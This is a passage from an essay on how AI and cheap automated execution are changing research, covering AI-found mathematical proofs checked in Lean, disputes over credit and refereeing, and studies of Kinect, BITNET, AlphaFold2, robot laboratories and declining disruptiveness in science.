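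Lean also let strangers work together without trusting one another's mathematics. Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* how people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and safely put them back together. In 2024 Tao tried this on a large scale with the Equational Theories Project. Volunteers took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as *x* · *y* = *y* · *x*, and asked which laws imply which others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Computer searches and automated provers settled more than 99.9% of them within about three weeks, but the last few took months and a good deal of human ingenuity. The project eventually settled them all and found that about 37% of the implications were true.

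Few mathematicians had been waiting for any of the project's twenty-two million answers. The project shows that cheap execution works well on many similar, mostly easy questions, but ordinary research consists largely of harder questions that have little in common.

Expectations had been far higher than this record justified. In 1993 the science writer John Horgan argued in a *Scientific American* cover story, "The Death of Proof", that simulations and machine-generated proofs were displacing traditional proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a reply titled *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*. Provers became useful for finding faults in computer chips and software, but most mathematicians kept working without them.

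### A model that guesses and a checker that refuses

Language models can suggest which proof step to try next, an ability the older provers lacked. They also make mistakes, but a proof assistant rejects every invalid step, much as the evaluator does in FunSearch.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was built around Lean from the outset according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), combined a neural network with a search program. The network proposes the next line of a Lean proof and estimates how promising the position is. Lean checks the line, and the search program explores the best continuations. The network then trains on the completed proofs. Unlike older provers, which started every problem with the same rules, AlphaProof improved through its searches, so later ones needed less computation.

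In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard, although it took up to three days on some problems and contestants get nine hours in total. Wang, in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, was unsurprised, because students already train for the olympiad on large sets of similar problems. The approach also worked on research problems, which have no such practice sets. By May 2026 an agent that proposed steps and checked them in Lean had solved nine of Erdős's open problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

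Models also learned to translate written proofs into Lean. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a multi-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. That is about 1.2 million lines a day, compared with about 100 per person per working day for Kepler's conjecture. Line counts overstate the gain, because AI tends to write far more code than it needs. The company Math Inc. used AI to formalise a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and later pruning cut the code from 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even with a generous allowance for such padding, formalisation had become thousands of times faster.

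### Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and Riemann

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The written proof is 166 pages long, and the model also verified the result in Lean, according to *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026). The result solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

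A dispute over credit began at once. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that it denied all the allegations. Alpöge and Buckmaster had themselves built on results by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. If Buckmaster is right, people had already chosen the approach, and the 88 hours measure only how long the agents took to carry it out.

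In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the equations can blow up even without an outside force, again with heavy use of AI. They had a computer build an approximate solution, then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this method one of the expected routes to the result.

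On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture along with hundreds of other results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to reporting that Torres (2026) cites in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the best standard approximation is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, says in texts quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and is too badly written to read without AI's help. Other researchers had heard rumours of the proof beforehand. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone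 result of their own before it appeared.

Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. It gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove it but raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. As recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

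Unlike most of OpenAI's October results, this proof took months of work guided by an expert. Alpöge says that he saw that two ideas from a simpler setting might combine and found the right place to try them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof adapts a method that makes certain polynomials vanish many times over at the same points. This repeated vanishing has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Claude's decisive suggestion was to imitate it with a long chain of constructions, and Claude also proposed the chain's length. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI had published on October 6, so the two companies' work was not entirely separate.

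Volunteers took about a day to verify a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could have read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several independent programs rechecked the logic. Two of those programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

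Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Two proofs in one day make it harder to attribute the year's results to a few lucky attempts.

This history does not isolate the effect of cheap execution, because machine judgment improved at the same time. For decades, provers moved right in the table as computers got faster, but they gained little. After 2023 they also moved down as their judgment improved, and the gains were much larger. This suggests that poor judgment had held provers back. But the new systems also used far more computing power than EQP, and nobody has tested how a 2026 model would do with the computing power of 1996. Judgment is also unusually easy to train in mathematics, because a checker can mark every attempt right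 or wrong.

### Reading and refereeing the results

Tao divides mathematical problem-solving into generating proofs, verifying them and digesting them, and thinks the first has advanced far more than the others. For most of history, correct proofs of hard results were scarce, and journals and careers developed around rewarding them, but such proofs are now abundant. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao compares this change to the one cheap sequencing brought to genetics. The comparison fits the obesity gene rather well, since geneticists also had a reliable result years before they could explain it.

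Formal checking can verify only proofs that have a formal version. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) counts about 722 preprints that OpenAI had uploaded by mid-October, of which about 42% came with Lean code, leaving around 420 for people to check. The paper describes most of the 722 as unreadable, and notes that OpenAI had already withdrawn at least 3 and corrected 12. Few had been read carefully by then, so the true error rate could be higher.

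Lean code can also leave gaps for a referee to find, because the formal statement may differ from what the mathematician meant, or the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose work Torres summarises, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written argument. The code still proves the theorem, but a reader who wants to learn from the paper cannot assume that Lean has checked the written argument.

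STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 in response to the surge in papers. Its committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. In November, the public list for 2027 had 1,665, about twice as many despite the cap.

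AI may relieve some of the pressure it creates. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page human attempt by Alessandro Masullo to prove the same theorem, which another expert had been reading for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for a usable statement of one part of the Unique Games proof, and the model assembled one from claims scattered through the paper.

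Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proofs. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of them. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain that proof from beginning to end. A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He expects other mathematicians to greatly simplify the argument, as Tao did within two days for the much shorter counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

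A proof used to be a good proxy for understanding, because a person could hardly produce one without understanding the mathematics. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that machine proofs weaken this link and that mathematicians should also give credit for "motivated explanations". Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, apply the same reasoning to hiring. They say a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour, so a list of papers no longer shows much about its author. They would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations.

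### Choosing what to prove

Someone must also decide which statements are worth proving. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond. If it went through all possible statements, it would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out, because a single line of text can express more statements than there are particles in the universe. Mathematicians find good questions while skipping nearly all of the bad ones, and Ord sees little evidence either way on whether AI can do this.

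Ord adds that a yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. This is true, but we can infer little from it about how the work is divided between posing the question and proving the answer. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, while its proof takes 17 million lines. Ord's more persuasive point is that laboratories cannot train models to ask good questions the way they train them to prove theorems, because nobody has a reliable test for a good question.

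In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career as a mathematician. One of his best theorems was easy to state once he had the right definitions, and its proof is only a few pages long. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing a framework in which it became simple. Other mathematicians took up that framework, and a 700-page book now develops it. But Bessis owed his professional standing to a different paper, which used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

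Ord also considers opening new fields, such as probability theory, more important than any single proof. Both essays appeared before the Navier–Stokes proof, but that proof and the Riemann proof answered long-standing questions, so they do little to refute either essay. The bizarre code in the Unique Games proof is a better reason to doubt the essays, because inventing a useful new object is close to what Bessis describes. Ord accepts that AI may learn these skills too, perhaps very quickly.

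### Solved problems as progress

A mathematician could reply that the field's goal was always to answer famous questions. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls this the "checklist model", in which progress means solving the major problems on a list, and contrasts it with a model in which mathematics is open-ended and its direction depends on human purposes. By the checklist model, 2026 was probably the most productive year in the history of mathematics.

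The case for the checklist is stronger than it may sound, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need nothing more became theorems as soon as it did. Volunteers have already combined the Lean proof with existing code to obtain another classical statement, Robin's inequality. (Some other results need broader versions of the hypothesis, which Alpöge has not proved.)

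Matrix multiplication is another example. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists had been looking for the smallest exponent ω such that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω operations. Many were confident that it was 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) greeted the result in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Algorithm designers can now stop looking for an exponent below 9/4 without reading the proof.

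## What researchers did when a tool suddenly became cheap

A tool that becomes cheap almost overnight gives cleaner evidence of its effect than screening, sequencing or theorem proving, which took years or decades to become cheap while much else changed. Economists measure how much output changed among researchers who could use the tool after it became cheap, then subtract the change among similar researchers who had no use for it. This *difference-in-differences* estimate gives the tool's effect, provided that both groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

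### A games controller in the laboratory

On November 4, 2010, Microsoft launched Kinect, an add-on for its Xbox games console that tracks players' movements. Until then, researchers who wanted a machine to follow moving objects in three dimensions had to write elaborate software to infer depth from flat pictures, or buy special cameras for $10,000 to $20,000 that still needed a lot of custom code. Kinect cost $150 and did much of this work. Microsoft had not meant it for science and at first threatened to call in law enforcement against anyone who tampered with it. Within a week of the launch, a Spanish student named Héctor Martín had released software that connected Kinect to other machines.

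Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used this accident to study what researchers do when a machine takes over part of their work. They followed 12,549 people who had already published on motion sensing ("experts" in the table) and 9,590 who first published on it after the launch ("newcomers"). They compared both groups with other engineers and computer scientists who had similar records before 2011.

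| Papers per researcher per year | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Similar researchers | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Newcomers | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Similar researchers | 1.09 | 1.02 |

The experts gained 0.07 papers a year while their counterparts lost 0.06, so the estimated effect is 0.13 papers a year. After adjusting for career stage and other factors, Furman and Teodoridis put the gain at 9% for experts and 65% for newcomers. Weighting the papers by citations gives similar gains, so the extra papers do not seem to have been weaker.

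Newcomers also moved to new questions. They covered 43% more distinct topics a year than their counterparts, whereas experts covered only 5% more. One researcher who had worked on sound waves began detecting seizures in infants by combining audio with video. An earlier 2018 study by Teodoridis found that research teams took on more specialists from outside motion sensing once the technology was widely available.

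The 65% gain for newcomers is probably too high. The study counts people as newcomers only if they went on to publish on motion sensing, so it leaves out anyone who bought a Kinect but never published on the subject. Researchers in a productive period are also more likely to publish on any given subject, including motion sensing. Excluding the motion-sensing papers lowers the newcomers' gain to 36%, but that figure has the same weakness. The 9% gain for experts is more trustworthy because they qualified as experts before Kinect existed.

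### Email between universities

BITNET, an early computer network, made collaboration easier by carrying email and data files between universities. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) examined every possible pair among 270 American universities, using 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals. BITNET connected three of these universities in 1981 and 225 by 1990. Because universities joined in different years, the study could compare pairs in which both were connected with pairs that were not yet both connected.

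Any given pair of universities published together in only about one year out of 750. Once both had BITNET, the rate rose by about 40%. It had not been rising beforehand, and connecting only one of the two made no clear difference. Both findings are what one would expect if BITNET caused the increase.

Mid-ranked universities gained the most. Their collaboration with top-ranked ones rose by 133%, and the increase was greatest when the two were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Northeastern University in the Boston area. This suggests that email works best between people who can meet. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let people divide up the work, with a top university running expensive equipment and sending the data to a partner for analysis.

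The study cannot show whether the network increased the total amount of research, because the seven journals published a fairly steady number of papers, so more papers from mid-ranked universities left less room for others. Patent counts have no such limit, and Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in teams that had not worked together before.

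### Two hundred million protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one protein's structure by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Biologists had solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, but they had used cheap DNA sequencing to get the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released 365,000 structures predicted by its AI system AlphaFold2, many of them nearly as accurate as an experiment. A year later it had released more than 200 million, all free.

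After AlphaFold2's release, structural biologists kept depositing experimental structures in the public archive at almost the same rate. Hill and Stein (2026) report this in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, which covers 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at the same pace. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period relied on data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects.

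Predictions do not fully replace experiments. In one comparison that Hill and Stein cite, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that experts keep doing the work they are trained for even after it has stopped being useful.

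AlphaFold2's predictions have made experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the resulting pattern. This is much quicker if they can start from a similar structure, such as the known structure of a related protein. Before AlphaFold2, proteins with a solved relative were about 40 percentage points more likely to be solved this way than proteins without one. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and more than half of the structures without a solved relative started from an AlphaFold2 prediction.

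### Did biologists explore more?

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a different conclusion about the number of experiments. They compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, AlphaFold2 raised the rate of new experimental structures by 41%. The whole increase came from proteins that already had an experimental structure, where deposits rose by 64%. The number of first structures did not increase, and a larger share of them were for close relatives of known proteins.

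These results are partly compatible with a flat total. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so their estimate would rise if researchers shifted from the poorly predicted proteins to the well-predicted ones, even without running more experiments. But that shift should have raised AlphaFold2's average confidence in the proteins people chose to study, and Hill and Stein found that it fell by about one point out of 100. A third study, by Qian, finds that researchers moved away from the best-predicted proteins. Mohnen and Gans adjust for other differences between proteins, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the direction of the shift remains unsettled.

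Biologists now publish more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or attached to other molecules, which AlphaFold2 predicts less well. This follow-up work is valuable in itself, but they publish fewer structures with entirely new folds. Mohnen and Gans worry about the decline because future AI systems will be trained on today's experiments, and individual laboratories have little reason to solve an obscure protein's structure just to improve someone else's model.

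The evidence is more encouraging for research that uses structures. Hill and Stein counted papers about what proteins do, excluding papers that report structures. After AlphaFold2, research on proteins with no earlier experimental structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that had one. The comparison cannot separate extra research from research diverted from familiar proteins. The rise need not conflict with the lack of first structures, since a biologist who can download a good prediction may no longer need an experimental structure.

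One of these papers came from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. The group knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2's prediction for a little-known protein, Tmem81, helped them guess that it joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that binds Bouncer. They confirmed this with experiments.

In drug research, Hill and Stein found no increase by 2024 in early tests of small molecules on the proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 had newly predicted. Their estimate is noisy, and their database omits most of companies' private research. Still, AlphaFold2 seems to have removed one bottleneck for basic biologists, while drug researchers also need to learn which of these proteins matter in disease.

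AlphaFold2 also changed how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists, though perhaps not for long. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates that this effect shrank between 2022 and 2024, and attributes the decline to better tutorials and a web version that let biologists use the tool on their own.

### A robot laboratory's new materials

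The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automates experiments as well as predictions. Robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with X-rays. Software then interprets the scan and chooses the next recipe. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One of their objections was that the software often matched the X-ray patterns badly, in ways a trained chemist would have noticed.

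Their other main objection was to the predictions that had supplied the targets. In a computer model, each element in a crystal usually has its own fixed positions. In many real materials, two similar elements share the same positions at random, and the X-ray patterns of the ordered and random versions can look much alike. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably random versions that chemists already knew.

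*Nature* later published a correction. The robots had mixed and baked the powders as intended, but the automated analysis used to identify the products was a poor substitute for an expert's judgment. Working out what the robots had made took people much longer than the 17 days of experiments.

By 2026 the A-Lab was running experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* People still set its direction, decide what to test next, and step in when a rack jams at night, which the robots cannot always fix. Until now researchers have seen only what went into each reaction and what came out, so the team is installing a furnace that will record reactions as they happen. That should give the software better evidence about what the lab has made.

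Automation is easier when success is simple to measure. Early in 2026 an OpenAI agent connected to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran more than 36,000 different reactions for making proteins without living cells. Success was measured by how much protein each dollar bought, so nobody had to decide whether the product was new to science. Scientific American reports that the agent cut production costs by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

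A widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. This result should not count as evidence, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", as quoted in an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). People still cite the paper in arguments about AI and science, and articles written before the announcement may cite it without a warning.

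### Seven hours a week

General-purpose AI reached nearly every field within a few years, leaving few unexposed researchers for comparison. Most of the evidence so far comes from usage records and scientists' own reports. The broadest study is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a catalogue of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

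The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that researchers in computational fields can test an idea entirely on a computer, though they may still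 run short of computing power or good data.

About half also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. This fits a Physics World report that papers using AI cluster more tightly around particular problems.

All these figures are self-reported, and people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them. The team recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google sells the kind of product it asked about. The hours saved are therefore weak evidence of faster discovery. The reports of a growing backlog seem more credible to me, since a company promoting AI has little to gain from them.

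OpenAI's data help to explain why laboratory work has not sped up as much as desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's AI use. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

More laboratory robots would help with the growing backlog only if the hypotheses in it are good. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

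At least some AI-generated hypotheses are very good. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés described the unpublished problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent in 2024. It returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own hypothesis first. Penadés could recognise the right answer because the team had already done the experiments. A laboratory starting from scratch would still have needed to test the five explanations.

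## More papers, fewer new directions

The studies of Kinect and BITNET counted papers by particular researchers, and a field can publish more papers without learning more. For science as a whole, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, cite a 500-fold rise in the rate of publication between 1900 and 2015. Research spending by the seven biggest national funders quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, quotes a calculation by Vincent Larivière that papers per researcher roughly doubled from 1996 to 2023.

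Progress is much harder to measure, but the available measures have not grown like this. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and they rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones. Nobel committees also honour older discoveries than they used to. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries they honoured were from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Great discoveries may have become rarer, or committees may just take longer to recognise them.

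### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known attempt to compare progress with effort is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is constant if a fixed number of researchers can keep something growing at a fixed percentage rate, and falling if the same growth takes more and more researchers.

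Moore's law is the clearest case Bloom and colleagues give of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was then. The 2017 version of their paper puts the decline at 6.8% a year. For corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so plant breeders had to double their research effort every 14 years to keep yields growing at the same rate. Eroom's law describes a similar decline in drug research.

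Research productivity across the American economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers for the whole economy by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so their measure of effort includes spending on machines and software. As with Eroom's law, the figures cannot show how much faster productivity would have fallen without cheaper tools.

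Critics have questioned both the input and output measures. On the input side, the blog Nintil objects that the result for Moore's law depends on which chip companies are included. A different list would change the size of the decline, but only a very different one would remove an 18-fold increase. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* argues against the paper's conclusion but calls Moore's law perhaps the most compelling evidence for it.

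The choice of output matters more. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, so going from a billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from a thousand to two thousand. Over the roughly 42 years their figures imply, chip density doubled about 21 times, which is roughly a two-million-fold increase. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity therefore rose more than 100,000-fold. Percentages make sense for people interested in economic growth, but a scientist who wants to know whether discoveries are becoming rarer may reasonably prefer another unit. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

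Patents are one alternative to counting papers. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes a study of 45 years of patenting by American firms, which found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms that patented more also became more productive, and that link stayed fairly steady. These findings weigh against the claim that ideas themselves are harder to find. But patent counts have the same weakness as paper counts, because firms can learn to get more patents out of the same invention.

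### Scoring a paper by what later papers cite

Other researchers have tried to measure new directions from citations. The CD index, also called the disruptiveness score, rests on the idea that a paper which changes its field makes earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite the new paper without citing what it built on. The score is

(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1.

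A hypothetical paper has two references. Over the next five years, six papers cite it but neither of its references, two cite both it and one of its references, and two cite only the references. It scores (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

| What happens to the paper | *F* | *B* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Thirty more papers cite only its references | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |
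| A database loses its list of references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the paper's influence is unchanged, but its score has fallen because other authors cited more of the older literature. In the third row, a clerical error has given the paper the highest possible score.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to some 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62, while a paper by Kohn and Sham that used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons scored −0.22. Both led to Nobel Prizes. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total grew, so their share fell.

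The averages fell fastest in the early decades, long before drug companies had screening robots or geneticists had chips. So even if the decline is entirely real, cheap automated execution cannot have started it.

### The papers with no references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bug in plotting software left the 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1, about 4% of the total, out of a chart. In a comparable open database, 97% of the papers with that score had no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues looked up 100 such papers, 93 did have references, which the database had missed.

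These records are more common in the early years, so they raise the early averages most. If 30% of one year's papers scored 1 because of missing references and the rest averaged 0.05, the year's average would be about 0.34. If a later year had no such errors, its average would be 0.05, and better record-keeping would account for the entire drop. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

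*Nature* published the critique by Holst's group on August 12, 2026, alongside a reply. In a longer version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk say that a fifth of their critics' sample is not research. That fifth includes editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Holst's group answers that it also reconstructed the original dataset and got the same result, but The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all* reports that Funk considers the reconstruction improper.

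The reply's most useful number comes from running the critics' own statistical model on the original data. With an adjustment for papers that have no references, the average score still falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. The reply compares this to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which sounds enormous. But the averages in the 2023 paper fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so what remains is roughly a fifth of the headline decline. (The comparison is rough, because the model also adjusts for other changes in how people cite.)

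A decline probably remains after the correction, but it is much smaller than the one that made the news. The title of the critics' published paper says that errors "can partially drive" the decline, a milder claim than the title of their 2024 draft. Vincent Ginis, who led their work, says in a statement from their university, VUB in Brussels, that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

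*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Three of the five people who compiled the list wrote the 2023 paper, and many of the studies use similar citation databases, so they may share errors. The more convincing studies don't rely on citation data. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

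Some evidence also points against a decline. Work by Alexander Petersen and colleagues on citation inflation (the table's second row), described in *The Economist*, suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980 if one includes citations that Park and his co-authors left out. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) finds that papers increasingly cite unusual combinations of earlier work, the opposite of what Park's team reported.

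Even an accurate disruption score might be a poor measure of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AlphaFold paper does not count as disruptive. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises an argument by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas or missing citations. The index is weak evidence for any claim about how fast science is advancing.

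### Too many papers to read

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and offered a reason why more papers might slow a field's progress. In fields with more papers published each year, the most-cited papers took a larger share of citations and were more likely to stay near the top, and new papers were less likely to join them.

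Chu and Evans think the cause is limited attention. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and everyone in it reads 200 of them, chosen at random, any two colleagues will have read about 40 of the same ones. If it publishes 100,000, they will usually have none in common. They can still refer to the famous papers that everyone knows, and an author who wants reviewers to understand a new paper has good reason to build on those. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Chu and Evans conclude that a deluge of papers "entrenches top-cited papers" and keeps new work out of the canon.

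This explanation fits the pattern, but that does not prove that the growing number of papers is the cause. Fields tend to grow as they mature, and a mature field may keep citing the same central results because they are correct, as biologists do with the structure of DNA.

The mechanism would matter a great deal for automated execution. If a tool helps everyone write twice as many papers, readers still have the same number of hours to read them. Papers would be like the candidates in drug screening, and the bottleneck would be the people who decide which ones deserve attention.

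### Scientists who use AI

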